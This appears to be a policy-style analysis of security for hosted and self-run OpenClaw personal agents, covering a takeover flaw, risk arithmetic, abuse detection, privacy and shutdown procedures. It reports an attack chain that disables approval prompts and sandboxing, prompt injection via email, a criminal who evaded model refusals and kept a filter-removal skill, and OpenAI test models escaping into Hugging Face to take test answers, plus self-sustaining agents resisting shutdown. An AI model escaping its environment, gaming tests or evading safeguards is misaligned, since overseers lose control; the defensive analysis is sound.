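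### The one-click takeover

An owner could have stayed off every one of those lists and still lost her agent to CVE-2026-25253, a flaw in versions of OpenClaw before 2026.1.29. (CVE numbers come from a public catalogue of software flaws.) Adversa AI, a security vendor, describes an attack that ran roughly like this:

1. The owner had used OpenClaw's control page, so her browser had stored the token that gives access to her Gateway.
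2. She opened a malicious link. It loaded the control page with an added instruction to connect to a Gateway at the attacker's address.
3. The control page connected there without asking her and sent the token.
4. The attacker's web page, running in her browser, used the token to connect to the real Gateway on her own machine.
5. The attacker turned off approval prompts, moved the agent's commands out of any sandbox, and ran whatever they liked.

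The default that accepts connections only from the same machine did not help, because the owner's browser was on that machine.

Researchers at DepthFirst found the flaw in late January, and OpenClaw fixed it shortly before the first public report on 3 February, according to the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification*. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, assessed the flaw that same day, and the official record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), includes its assessment. CISA rated the possible impact as total, but it knew of no use of the flaw beyond a demonstration and judged that attackers could not automate the attack. In the spring, CISA's list of flaws that attackers are known to have used still did not include this one, according to OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026). Nobody has documented a wave of takeovers, though some attacks may have gone unnoticed.

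A hosted copy of OpenClaw contains the same code, so hosting would not have removed this flaw. Before the fix, a host's customers were about as vulnerable as anyone else, though an attacker would have gained access to a container instead of a laptop. Once a fix is out, a host can update every customer in one night, while self-hosters update when they hear about it. In February, after this fix was available, SecurityScorecard found 12,812 instances open to remote code execution. The hosting business had barely begun by then, so there is no hosted group from the same weeks to compare them with.

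### What version 2.0 leaves to the owner

The Register criticised OpenClaw 2.0 for storing secrets unencrypted and leaving sandboxing off by default, and OpenClaw's own documentation confirms both. *Shared secret store and egress proxy* warns that stored values "are not encrypted at rest", though the operating system lets only the owner's user account open the database file that holds them. Nvidia's NemoClaw protects its credentials in the same way, according to the company's *Where does an AI coding agent store its API keys* (2026).

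The missing encryption is the smaller problem, because a self-run agent, like a hosted one, needs access to its decryption key overnight, and an intruder on the machine could get the key too. Encryption would still protect a backup that ended up in the wrong hands, while full-disk encryption already protects the data on a stolen laptop.

Leaving the sandbox off matters more. If a hidden instruction in an email gets the agent to run a command, that command runs on the same machine as the Gateway's credentials and, for people who use their everyday computer, all their other files. OpenClaw includes a credential-broker proxy that adds some of those credentials only to requests for destinations the owner has approved. Like the sandbox, the proxy was off by default, and it still was in late October. Sandboxed commands also cannot use it.

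OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs* also advises self-hosters to encrypt the disk, run the Gateway under its own user account, and restrict access to a folder that may hold secrets in about a dozen places. One command reports risky settings. An experienced administrator could do all this in an afternoon, but someone who chose OpenClaw because version 2.0 was easy to install probably won't. A host could do it for them, but hosts run the same software, and most don't tell customers which of these protections they have turned on.

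### Average risk and the risk of losing everyone

Even if a host protects the typical customer better than self-hosting would, all of its customers could be compromised at once. The following example uses invented numbers to separate the risk to a typical customer from the risk of a mass compromise.

If 10,000 people run their own agents, and each has a 5% chance per year of losing control of the agent to an attacker, the expected number of compromises is 10,000 × 0.05 = 500 per year. If the compromises are independent of one another, the standard deviation, a measure of how much a typical year differs from the average, is √(10,000 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 22. A year with more than 600 compromises would then occur less than once in 100,000 years.

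Another 10,000 people use one host. Each year, an attacker has a 1% chance of taking over the host and compromising every agent. In a year without a takeover, each customer has a 1% chance of an individual compromise. The expected number of compromises per year is 0.01 × 10,000 + 0.99 × 100 = 199, well under half the figure for self-hosting. But the standard deviation is about 985, and no year is close to the average. On average, 99 years in 100 have about 100 compromises each, and one has 10,000.

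The host loses its advantage if the yearly chance of a total compromise reaches about 4%. If that chance is *q*, the hosted average is 10,000*q* + 100(1 − *q*), or 100 + 9,900*q*, which equals the self-run average of 500 when *q* = 400/9,900.

The translator cares mainly about her average risk, which falls from 5% to about 2% when she moves to the host. Whether 9,999 strangers lose their agents on the same night makes little difference to her, but it matters a great deal to the banks and email providers that would have to help them all, and to an attacker who wants thousands of agents acting together. A government could therefore reasonably prefer self-hosting, despite its higher average risk, even if every customer reasonably preferred the host. On the other hand, a host that discovers a mass break-in can write to everyone affected, while some of the 500 self-hosters might never find out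 they had been breached.

### Where the example is too simple

Self-hosters share security risks because they run the same program and download the same add-ons. CVE-2026-25253 and Claw Chain each affected all of them at once. Cyera reports that the security company Koi checked 2,857 add-ons, called skills, in OpenClaw's public marketplace and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of them from a single campaign.

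The example can allow for this without changing the 5% average. Suppose each self-hoster has a 3% risk in nine years out of ten, and a shared flaw raises it to 23% in the tenth. The expected number of compromises is still 500, but the standard deviation rises from 22 to about 600. In the bad year, about 2,300 self-hosters would be compromised, and no one would be responsible for notifying them.

Hosts are exposed to many of the same flaws as people who run their own agents. This can include hosts that develop their own agents, because companies often base proprietary agents on open-source ones or copy their code outright, according to *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026). When a flaw is shared, safety therefore depends mostly on who patches it first, which favours a competent host.

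The example also assumes the host's risk is fixed at 1%, but that risk probably depends on what an attacker stands to gain. Few criminals would spend a month attacking one translator's server, but a control plane that leads to 80,000 credentials could justify the effort. The October attackers went after companies that store other people's keys. Larger hosts can also spend more on security, so risk doesn't necessarily rise with size. But the host in the example would lose its entire advantage if growth raised its risk from 1% to 4%.

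But assuming that a break-in exposes every customer is pessimistic. Railway's attacker decrypted variables from at most 1.85% of its workspaces. If the hypothetical host could always stop an intruder who had reached a fifth of its customers, its chance of a break-in would have to reach about 20% a year, instead of 4%, before self-hosting was safer on average. Responding quickly could therefore matter as much as prevention, and hosts' record on speed is mixed, from Smithery's quick repair to Mittwald's eight-day delay.

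Someone who would otherwise leave an unpatched Gateway on a rented server is probably safer with a careful host. The case for hosting is much weaker for an expert who patches promptly, turns on the sandbox and keeps the Gateway off the internet. She already has most of the protection a host would provide, and hosting would add the risk of a break-in at the host.

### Measurements that would settle it

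The most useful missing figure is the yearly rate of confirmed takeovers for hosted and self-run agents, using the same definition for both. Even the number of self-hosters is unknown. Computer security companies could help estimate it. CrowdStrike's *What Security Teams Need to Know About OpenClaw, the AI Super Agent* explains that the company's software can list the machines on which OpenClaw is installed, but only those its customers manage, so hobbyists would be missing. The OpenClaw Foundation could fill part of that gap by asking owners to let their agents report a version number.

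Model providers and Google are better placed to count the takeovers. When Anthropic or OpenAI cancels a stolen key, it could record whether the key had been used from a known host's servers. Google could do something similar with stolen mailbox tokens, since a host normally registers its own app.

Companies that scan for exposed agents could measure patching by rescanning the same agents after each release. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* describes a dashboard the company refreshes every fifteen minutes, so the data may already exist. The data would cover only agents that a scan can reach.

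Hostinger could run the cleanest comparison, because it has both managed and self-hosting OpenClaw customers on the same network and its records of hijacked servers would cover both groups. Self-hosting customers, who choose root access, are probably more skilled, so a fairer test would assign volunteers to the two plans at random. If the true hijacking rates over a year were 5% and 2%, a trial with about 600 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

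No such trial could measure the risk of a total compromise, because all the hosted volunteers would share one host. Measuring it would require records from many hosts, including those reluctant to publish them. Fifty hosts over two years make 100 host-years. If each host independently had a 4% yearly chance of a total compromise, the chance of seeing none in that time would be less than 2%. If the yearly chance were 1%, the chance of seeing none would be about 37%. Two years without a total compromise at any of the fifty hosts would therefore be good evidence that the risk is below the break-even point, though weaker evidence if all fifty relied on the same supplier.

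## What a host can see and whether it can detect abuse

A host can stop or report a takeover only if it notices one. Suppose the translator's agent sends 400 emails at three in the morning, each with a link to a payment page. She may be using the agent to commit fraud, an outsider may have taken it over with a hidden instruction, or it may have misunderstood a request to chase unpaid invoices and written to her whole address book.

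The emails could look identical in all three cases, but the host should respond differently to each. If an outsider has control, contacting the translator helps because she can confirm that she didn't send the emails. If she is the fraudster, contacting her gives her a chance to delete the evidence. If the agent made a mistake, pausing it may be enough, and she doesn't need to replace her credentials.

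Agents sometimes cause harm that nobody asked for. *Google Says Gemini Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Google's model got into the systems of three real companies during an evaluation. CX Today's *OpenAI Wants Enterprises to Trust Its Frontier Models With Sensitive Customer Data* reports that OpenAI's models breached the AI platform Hugging Face during testing. Both incidents happened in tests, so they are weak evidence of how often an agent that manages a mailbox would cause such harm.

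### What each company can see

Several companies handle part of the translator's agent, and each could record different things about it. The table lists what each company could technically record, which is usually more than it keeps.

| Company | Prompts and replies | Tool calls | Network traffic | Identity | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | everything sent to its own models | what the model requests, and results the runtime sends back | only the connection to itself | whoever owns the API key, which may be the host | the model bill |
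| Independent host | everything that passes through the runtime | all of them, including whether they worked | every destination, time and volume | the customer's account and connected accounts | the hosting fee, sometimes the model bill |
| Developer host | everything | all of them | everything from the agent's cloud computer | the user's account, often with years of chats | the subscription, if there is one |
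| Message channel | messages between user and agent, unless encrypted end to end | none, unless a message mentions them | only connections to itself | a phone number or bot account | usually nothing |
| Connected service, such as Gmail | none | requests to itself | only connections to itself | its own account holder and the host's app | its own sales |

Whether the model provider knows who a host's customers are depends on how the host charges for the model. Cloudways customers use their own model keys, so the provider has a name and payment card for each of them. A host that includes the model in its price may use one key for everybody, in which case all their usage appears to the provider to come from a single customer.

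More companies may be involved than the table suggests. Agento, another OpenClaw host, rents its infrastructure from the German company Hetzner, which can see where the servers connect. Some users also send their requests through a router, a service that relays traffic between the agent and several model providers. Risky Bulletin's *Malicious LLM proxy routers found in the wild* describes a study that checked 28 paid and 400 free routers for misconduct, such as inserting commands into a model's response. A router can read as much as a model provider can, and a customer may know nothing about its operator.

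### What only the host can see

A customer who wants help with a crime can split the work between models from different providers. One model lists the weaknesses in a company's software, another writes the program that exploits them, and each provider sees a request that a security student might make. An independent host sees both requests because they leave from the same runtime. Kilo Code advertised that it routed KiloClaw's traffic to more than 500 models through its own gateway, which would give it a particularly clear view of such requests.

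The host can also connect an agent's actions across different accounts. If an agent reads a password-reset email, logs in to a shop and changes the delivery address, the mail provider sees an opened message and the shop sees an ordinary login. Only the host sees the whole sequence, unless the model provider also receives every step as text.

A host can probably best detect takeovers by comparing the model's tool calls with what the runtime did. If the runtime downloads a mailbox without a matching tool call, someone else may be controlling it. This doesn't help with prompt injection, because the injected text causes the model itself to issue the call. It also fails if a thief copies the mailbox's access token and uses it from another computer. Google might then notice an unfamiliar IP address, but the host would see none of the activity.

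A host can detect some attacks only by comparing activity across customers. Suppose 300 agents install the same skill update and within an hour all contact an address that none of them has used before. Each agent's log contains one unremarkable connection, but the 300 together suggest that the skill has been poisoned. A model provider can make similar comparisons across many hosts, though only for agents that use its models. A developer host has both views, but only of its own agents.

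### From a log to an appeal

To use any of this, a host needs a process that starts with recording activity and ends with correcting its own mistakes. For the translator's 400 emails, the process would go roughly as follows.

The runtime logs each message with its time, recipient and the instruction that prompted it. The longer the host keeps this log, the more it can find later. In 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30 days' retention for its most capable models because it considers this essential for detecting attacks spread over many requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). In the same article, OpenAI's head of product policy, Aleah Houze, gave an example of two conversations that would each reveal little alone. A person asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and in another asks about remote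 access or which security tools can detect it.

Software then checks the log and flags possible abuse. A simple rule might flag any agent that writes to more than 100 new addresses in an hour. This rule is easy to explain and takes little computing power, but a spammer can evade it by staying just below the limit. A classifier, often another AI model, can check the text of the emails for signs of fraud.

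A human reviewer looks at some of the flagged cases and would want to see whether the translator asked for the emails, whether an incoming message contained hidden instructions, and where the payment link goes. Most of that is private. According to a statement quoted in the forum thread *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, Anthropic logs all human access to the data it retains under the new rule, which should at least discourage people from reading it without a reason.

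For the host's next step, OneClickClaw's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) lists warnings, rate limits, suspension and termination. A rate limit suits the translator's case well because it stops most of the damage while the host investigates.

Finally, the translator needs a way to object, which is harder if the host can't show her the evidence or hasn't read it. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system for businesses, previewed in August, in which the customer receives the full alert and OpenAI receives only its category and severity. A customer who wants to appeal can choose to share the underlying content. This protects an innocent customer's privacy until she needs to defend herself, when she has to give some of it up.

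### Why most alarms are wrong

Abuse is probably rare among paying customers, which makes even a good detector's flags unreliable. As an invented example, suppose a host runs 100,000 agents, of which 100 are abusive, and its detector catches 90% of the abusive agents and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 90 abusive agents and 999 others.

The detector then raises 90 true alarms and 0.01 × 99,900 = 999 false ones, so only about one in twelve of the 1,089 alarms is correct. A host that suspended every flagged agent would cut off about eleven innocent customers for each guilty one. At 20 minutes per alarm, checking them all would take 363 hours, or about nine weeks' work for one person. That is manageable if the alarms accumulate over a year, but if the detector produced that many every day, the host would need about 45 full-time reviewers.

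More evidence can quickly change the odds that an agent is abusive. Before any alarm, those odds are 100 to 99,900, or 1 to 999. An alarm is 90 times as likely for an abusive agent (90%) as for an innocent one (1%), so it multiplies the odds by 90, giving 90 to 999, or about 1 to 11. A second alarm that was equally accurate and completely independent would multiply them by 90 again, to about 8 to 1 in favour of abuse.

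| Invented case | True alarms | False alarms | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| A second, equally good and independent check | 81 | 10 | 89% |
| A second check that clears only 80% of the false alarms | 81 | 200 | 29% |
| One detector, while attackers control 2,000 agents | 1,800 | 980 | 65% |

The second row is too optimistic, because real checks tend to make the same mistakes. A security consultant who scans clients' websites with permission would trigger both a rule about network traffic and a classifier that reads prompts. The third row allows for this overlap, and most alarms are still wrong. Written permission from the client would be better evidence than another automatic check, particularly if the client confirmed it.

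The last row is more encouraging, because it shows that the detector's alerts are mostly right during a mass takeover. They are mostly wrong on an ordinary day, when there is much less abuse to find. Hosts are therefore better placed to notice a mass takeover, the disaster that concentration makes possible, than a single dishonest customer. In a takeover, they can also easily gather more evidence by asking customers whether they recognise what their agents did. This works poorly against a dishonest customer, who will say yes.

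### What hosts and model providers do

The independent hosts' terms mostly list what customers may not do. Operator's *Terms of Service* forbids unlawful use, malware, spam and violating others' rights, and reserves the right to suspend or terminate accounts. OpenClawInstall.AI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) adds phishing and attempts at unauthorised access. These rules give a host grounds to act once it knows about abuse, which it could learn about from a victim's complaint without monitoring anyone. The number of accounts these hosts have suspended, and how they found each one, would be much better evidence of whether they monitor for abuse.

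Cloudways's terms require the customer to review the agent's actions and make her "solely responsible" for everything it does, including skills it creates by itself. She must also follow the acceptable-use policy of DigitalOcean, the cloud company that owns Cloudways. This arrangement is reasonable for an agent's mistakes, since the customer knows best what she wanted. It works poorly for takeovers, which can happen while she is asleep, and does not help when the customer herself is using the agent for abuse.

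OpenAI, a developer host, describes more active checks. Its *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) lists a separate check before a Dot acts. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) explains that users can see each step of a task in an Activity view and must take over for the most sensitive actions, such as transferring money or changing a password. These checks suit the agent's own mistakes and prompt injection, but a user committing fraud would approve the fraudulent actions.

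OpenAI relies on monitoring to detect misuse by customers. Under its *Privacy Policy* (2026), it collects internet addresses, device details and records of how people use its services. OpenAI is developing features to keep data private from its own staff, but it has said that automated systems will watch for serious misuse and that the gravest risks, such as threats to someone's life or a massive cyberattack, may go to human reviewers. Çıtak (2025), in *OpenAI report reveals it scans chats to stop spies and criminals*, reported that this kind of monitoring had led OpenAI to disrupt more than 40 malicious networks. Users could not opt out of the monitoring, although they could opt out of having their chats used to train future models.

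Those 40 networks show that a model provider can find organised abuse, but the share it finds is unknown because nobody knows how many networks OpenAI missed. No published figure for agents corresponds to the 90% in the invented example.

Business customers have objected to the logs that such monitoring needs. PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Palantir Restrict Anthropic’s Fable Over Data Retention* (2026) named Booz Allen Hamilton and Novo Nordisk among the other companies limiting where they used Anthropic's best models. Anthropic then relaxed its data retention requirement, but its help pages still list retention as the standard policy for its Fable models. They offer eligible organisations a temporary exemption for their own internal applications, until they can keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*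 therefore overstates the change by calling it a reversal.

An independent host that serves the public would probably not qualify for that exemption, because its customers' agents are not really an internal application. Private individuals have even less bargaining power. Axios noted that OpenAI's system for businesses doesn't cover people on its consumer plans, including the Plus and Pro subscribers who use Dots.

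### The attacks on 27 companies

A criminal campaign from the summer of 2026 is a good test of who could notice abuse in practice. *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company* (Sela, 2026) describes how the security company Gambit reconstructed the campaign from the attacker's server. Between 10 and 15 September, the attacker launched 105 attack projects and got into at least 27 companies. The thefts included at least 600,000 credit card records from two companies.

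The operator used three open-source programs. Strix looked for weaknesses in websites, Cairn carried out attacks from start to finish, and Hermes coordinated the campaign. Hermes closely resembles a personal agent because it has a lasting memory, scheduled jobs and skills that it writes itself. Over 260 sessions the operator typed only 1,951 prompts, mostly short orders such as "read the vulnerability report and start".

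Constantin (2026) reported in *AI agents stole 600,000 credit card records for $25 a scan* that the agents' clean-up routines destroyed data at a bicycle retailer. Gambit found instructions in the operator's playbook that could cause such damage, so the case involves both abuse by a customer and harm that the operator may not have intended.

All of this ran on the operator's own server, so no agent host could have watched it. The server's internet provider could have noticed the scanning. In late August, Strix ran 146 scans against 138 targets and used 633 hours of scanner time in 195 hours, an average of more than three scans at once. But security consultants use Strix too, and the provider couldn't tell from traffic alone whether a target had given permission.

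Anthropic received the requests from Hermes. Its newer models refused them, so the operator switched to an older one, Claude Opus 4.6. That pattern is suspicious, but the requests came through OpenRouter, which passes traffic to many model providers. Unless OpenRouter identified the customer, Anthropic would have had trouble linking the refused requests to the later ones. It also couldn't see the work that Strix and Cairn did with models from the Chinese developers Z.ai and DeepSeek.

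OpenRouter could see the most. One account had paid for all the models and spent $7,005.71 in four weeks, and its daily use then roughly doubled. Many software companies spend more, so the spending alone would not have stood out, but the prompts would have if OpenRouter had examined them.

A company hosting managed agents could have seen still more. OneClickClaw offers Hermes Agent, apparently the same program, and Cloudways lists Hermes as coming soon. If the operator had run Hermes on a host's machine, the files there would have included 121 skills, 78 of them for attacks and one for removing Hermes's own content filters. A simple scan of skill files might have found these. An honest security consultant could have many of the same attack skills, but would have less use for the one that removes filters and could show the clients' permission.

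The operator would presumably have avoided a host that ran such scans, because anyone who can run this campaign can easily rent a server. Hosts that monitor are therefore likely to catch careless abusers and hijacked agents more often than skilled criminals. A later case suggests the same. Beinsure's *Cyber hackers use autonomous AI agents to breach over 100 company websites* (2026) describes how a researcher at the security company NorForge uncovered attacks on more than 1,200 websites after finding Cairn control panels open to the internet. The attacker was again a Chinese speaker using Cairn, so it may be the same person. In both cases, the evidence that exposed the campaign came from the attacker's own systems.

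### A log that records a life

The best evidence for detecting abuse is also the most private. A month of the translator's log would contain her letters, her income, her doctor's appointments, the quarrel with her sister, and the times she approves drafts, which show when she is awake. An agent's log reveals what a person wondered about, as a search engine's records do, but also what she did about it and what other people wrote to her.

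Those other people never chose the host. The translator's sister, for example, has not accepted its terms. Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* raises the question of what happens to the data of a user's family and employer when an agent reads a calendar and a mailbox. The translator herself also has limited control over what her agent remembers. Xcelcor reports that people who use Dots can't currently view or delete individual Dot memories.

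An intruder can steal whatever a company records. Between July and November 2026, the security company Dragos planted unique links and fake credentials in about two million prompts to see whether anybody used them. Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenRouter Boots Three AI Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* that at least three companies that run models showed signs of a break-in or of breaking their own data policies. OpenRouter dropped three providers and removed the "zero data retention" label from 125 connections to models. A promise not to keep prompts offers little protection against an intruder who copies them as they arrive, but if the company keeps logs for 30 days, the intruder can also steal the previous month's prompts.

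People who want monitoring have several replies, and each protects some privacy by letting some abuse through.

The host could keep only metadata, meaning the times, destinations and sizes of an agent's connections but not their content. That would be enough to notice Strix's scans or the translator's 400 emails, but not a fraudster who writes persuasive letters to five pensioners. If 60 of the 100 abusive agents in the invented example worked that way, a host that kept only metadata could catch at most 40. Metadata can also reveal private information. For example, weekly connections to a cancer clinic suggest that the user is being treated for cancer.

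Staff could instead read content only after an automatic flag, which is roughly what OpenAI does when it escalates the most serious cases to human reviewers. The host would still miss the ten abusive agents that its detector doesn't flag. False alarms would also harm privacy, because reviewers would open the logs of 999 innocent people to find 90 guilty ones. Asking customers before opening their logs would spare many innocent people this intrusion, but it would also warn the guilty ones.

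Alternatively, the user could hold the logs, for example encrypted with a key that only she has. After a takeover, she would gladly open them for an investigator, but an abusive customer would refuse or delete them, so most of the evidence of abuse would be lost. This option can also fail in a takeover if the intruder can erase the logs or the agent has access to the key.

OpenAI's system for businesses tries to avoid this drawback by having software read the customer-held logs and send OpenAI's staff only a warning, without the content. The customer's privacy then depends on what the software can send out and who can change it. Confidential computing has the same problem with updates. Staff also have to rely on the software's judgement, because they see only a category and a severity score. If eleven in twelve warnings are false, staff can't use that information to work out which one is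 right.

### Hosts that promise not to look

Some independent hosts advertise that they don't see their customers' conversations. Ampere.sh's *Privacy Policy* (2026) states that the company built its service so that it "cannot see your conversations", and then lists the model keys and messaging tokens it collects. Depending on the messaging service, a token may let its holder read new messages sent to the agent. The word "cannot" is therefore too strong unless Ampere.sh has blocked its own staff and systems from accessing those tokens.

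ClawdHost's *Privacy Policy* (2026) is more careful. The company promises that it does not access, read or store conversations, but admits that it has a management channel into each customer's server, which it says it never uses for chat data. An honest company can keep this promise, but the promise does not protect customers from an intruder who takes over the channel.

Either promise conflicts with detecting abuse that shows up only in content. Without reading conversations, ClawdHost could still watch network traffic, scan for known malicious skills and respond to complaints. But it could not tell whether the translator asked for her 400 emails unless she chose to show it the log. A host that forbids fraud but refuses to read conversations will mostly learn about fraud from victims.

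KeepClaw's *Privacy Policy* (2026) makes a narrower commitment, never to sell customers' conversations or use them to train AI models. This leaves KeepClaw room to investigate abuse, but gives much weaker assurance to customers who don't want strangers reading their mail. A host could offer something in between by promising to open content only after a specified kind of alarm, record who opened it and tell the customer afterwards. Customers could check the promise against the notices they receive, though a dishonest host could leave some out.

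## Stopping an agent at its host

Once a host knows that the translator's agent is sending fraudulent emails, an instruction to "shut it down" could mean any of six acts. If the host performs only one of them, the fraud may continue.

| Act | Who can do it | What can continue afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Pause or end the runtime's process | the host, or the customer if the host gives her a button | a thief's use of copied tokens; a monitor that restarts the process |
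| Cut the agent's network access | the host, or the company that rents it servers | timers and local commands; a thief's use of copied tokens |
| Block model calls | the model provider, or the host if it controls the key or the connection | scripts the agent has already written; the agent itself, if it can switch models |
| Revoke credentials | the owner, the service that issued them, sometimes the host | access through every credential that nobody has cancelled |
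| Cancel scheduled jobs | the host or the customer | jobs the agent set up elsewhere, such as an email Gmail will send at noon |
| Delete stored state | the host, or the customer through the host | tokens that still work; backups |

### The first hour

Suppose an outsider has taken over the agent with a hidden instruction. The translator pays Anthropic for the model through her own key, and an independent host runs everything else. The host's night engineer should probably pause the agent's process first. Pausing it stops the emails but keeps its working memory, which may contain the attacker's latest instructions. Ending the process erases that memory.

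Killing the agent may not stop it for long. VentureBeat reported that KiloClaw monitored its customers' agents to prevent the "3 am crash", in which OpenClaw stops running overnight on a home computer and nobody notices. A monitor like that could restart an agent that the engineer had just killed, so the engineer has to switch off the monitor too. Kilo also gave KiloClaw customers one control that restarted OpenClaw and another that stopped the machine, applied updates and started it again. Using either one to stop a hijacked agent would bring it back with its files intact.

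The engineer next cuts the agent's network access, so that it can't send anything when it is woken for examination. The attacker may also have scheduled a job to run later. Scheduled jobs are stored on disk and survive a pause, so the engineer should disable them but keep their text as evidence of what the attacker planned.

Stopping an agent at its host doesn't block a thief who has already copied the agent's refresh token and the host's client secret. Google doesn't check whether the agent is running, so the thief could keep reading the user's mail until somebody cancelled the agent's access grant.

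She also has to revoke seven other credentials. *NostrAgent* (2026), which proposes an identity system for agents, notes that revoking access at one layer of today's systems does not revoke it at the next, so each key has to be withdrawn separately. If she cancelled only the Gmail token, an agent that was still running could keep sending messages over WhatsApp, because, according to OpenClaw's *Security*, an agent with access to the message tool can by default send across different chat services. And if the attacker had used the agent's access to create a forwarding rule in her mailbox, the rule would keep working after every token was revoked, until somebody removed it in Gmail.

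Deleting the agent's stored state should come last, if at all. Pogorelec reported that OpenClaw 2.0 keeps conversations in an SQLite database, so deleting that database would destroy the record of them. That record may contain the hidden instruction, which is the translator's best evidence that she didn't order the fraud. It may also list the 400 people who need a warning. Deletion doesn't cancel any tokens, and it can erase the only list of those that someone still has to cancel.

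OpenClaw tells operators to contain the problem, rotate the credentials, audit the system and collect evidence, in that order. This order is sensible for limiting harm, but a careful host would copy the disk right after the pause, because rotating credentials and repairing settings change files that an investigator might need.

### Stopping the runtime and stopping the model

An independent host can stop the runtime, and a model provider can stop the model's replies. If Anthropic blocked the translator's key, the agent could no longer make new decisions. But if it had already written a script to email everyone in her address book one at a time, the script would keep running without the model until it ran out of addresses or the host stopped it.

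Blocking an agent's access to one model may also stop it only temporarily. On 4 April 2026, Claude Max subscriptions stopped working with OpenClaw and other outside agents. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) explains that agents running continuously used far more computing than a flat subscription paid for, and that Anthropic was pushing the agents' developers towards paying by usage. Kilo's *The Claudepocalypse Survival Guide* (2026) told users that their installations, skills and automations still worked and only needed "a new brain". Kilo sold access to hundreds of other models, so this was partly an advertisement, but the description was accurate, because the agents had no working model only until their owners changed a setting or a payment method.

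The advantage of a model provider's block over a host's switch is that it applies wherever the customer runs the agent. A cancelled API key stops working at every host and on the translator's own laptop, so the provider can interrupt self-hosted agents that no host can reach.

A developer host can stop both the runtime and the model, and so can an independent host that runs an openly licensed model on its own servers. OpenAI has published the most detail about how quickly such a stop can work, though for its research rather than for Dots. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a research job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. A Japanese news report on a broader OpenAI post of 18 November, *Managing frontier AI risk*, gives the same figure (日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026).

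The Chinese news report 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains the mechanism:

1. A monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room.
2. The next time the job requests a reply from a model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
3. If somebody has marked the job as stopped, the software refuses.

The delay can last up to 35 seconds because the software stores recent permissions for a short time instead of checking afresh. OpenAI is trying to shorten the delay. The system works by refusing the next request, so it presumably would not interrupt a command already running, such as the translator's email script.

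Control Room also fails closed, meaning that if it crashes or somebody tampers with it, the software refuses every request it covers. This works well for research jobs, which can wait. If a consumer host adopted the same rule, any failure of its control system would stop millions of people's agents, and anyone able to crash that system could cause an outage deliberately. 凤凰网 adds that OpenAI has separate takedown arrangements for its public services, so the 35-second figure can't be assumed to apply to Dots.

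Most of the delay in stopping an agent usually comes before the shutdown itself. On 20 September 2026, an agent in an OpenAI training run reached the public internet, as Stan reported in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (2026). An alert fired about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful contact with an outside chatbot, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

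At one email every nine seconds, the translator's script would send four emails in 35 seconds, 80 in 12 minutes, and another 1,000 in two and a half hours.

### The agents that reached Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models, tested how useful an off switch is when an agent's activity is spread over several companies. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack computer systems. The models got out of the test environment and into Hugging Face's systems, where they took answers to the test. According to OpenAI (2026), they also used exposed credentials to enter one account at each of four other services. They relayed traffic through one account, stored data in another, and only read data in the other two.

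The agents used computers belonging to companies including Modal, which rents out computing for AI. Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, said a customer had published an endpoint (an address where a program accepts requests) that let anyone on the internet run code in the customer's sandboxes. Nolan reported in *The runaway OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face also breached a customer* (2026) that the agents used this endpoint but did not compromise Modal's own platform.

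Modal could close the customer's sandboxes, and Hugging Face did stop the intruders on its own systems. Neither could stop the models, which were still running at OpenAI and could have looked for another way in. OpenAI could, but for days it did not know that it needed to. Nolan, citing Reuters, reports that the agents began trying to get out around 9 July and were inside Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, but that OpenAI's staff did not connect the break-in to their own test until the weekend of 18 July and contacted Hugging Face on 20 July.

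Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, points out that the models' weights, the numbers that make up a neural network, stayed on OpenAI's computers throughout, so somebody could have found those computers and unplugged them. OpenAI later deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model involved. Shutting down a model this way is harder once it is on sale, because large models run in data centres around the world and their developer may not control all of them, according to a Bloomberg article that Stan cites.

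A company that hosts personal agents would often be in Modal's position. It could stop anything an agent was doing on its machines, but not what the agent was doing through accounts elsewhere. Its logs might be the only record of which other companies to warn, which is another reason to keep them.

### Agents that can pay for another host

Ball calls the July agents rogue but not sovereign, because they did not try to copy their weights or find other computers to run on. The term "sovereign" comes from *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which defines a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that can acquire the resources to keep itself running, and can plan and act without ongoing human participation. Such an agent can also copy or move itself between providers, which makes it hard for any one company to shut down.

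They describe four levels of independence. At the first, a person supplies the accounts, computing and money, so ending the process or revoking the credentials stops the agent. The translator's agent belongs here. At the second level, the agent earns enough to cover its own costs:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

E[R] is the agent's expected revenue over some period, and the terms on the right are its costs for the model, other tools, servers, payment fees and failed attempts. The paper cites one agent that earned about $200 in a week from more than 2,000 automatically written blog posts, and a report by the developer MiniMax that its model could run for about a dollar an hour, or $168 a week. These are different systems, so the $32 difference doesn't show whether either covers its costs, but the threshold is evidently not millions of dollars. An agent that meets the threshold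 still depends on one host or account, and that host can stop it however much money it has.

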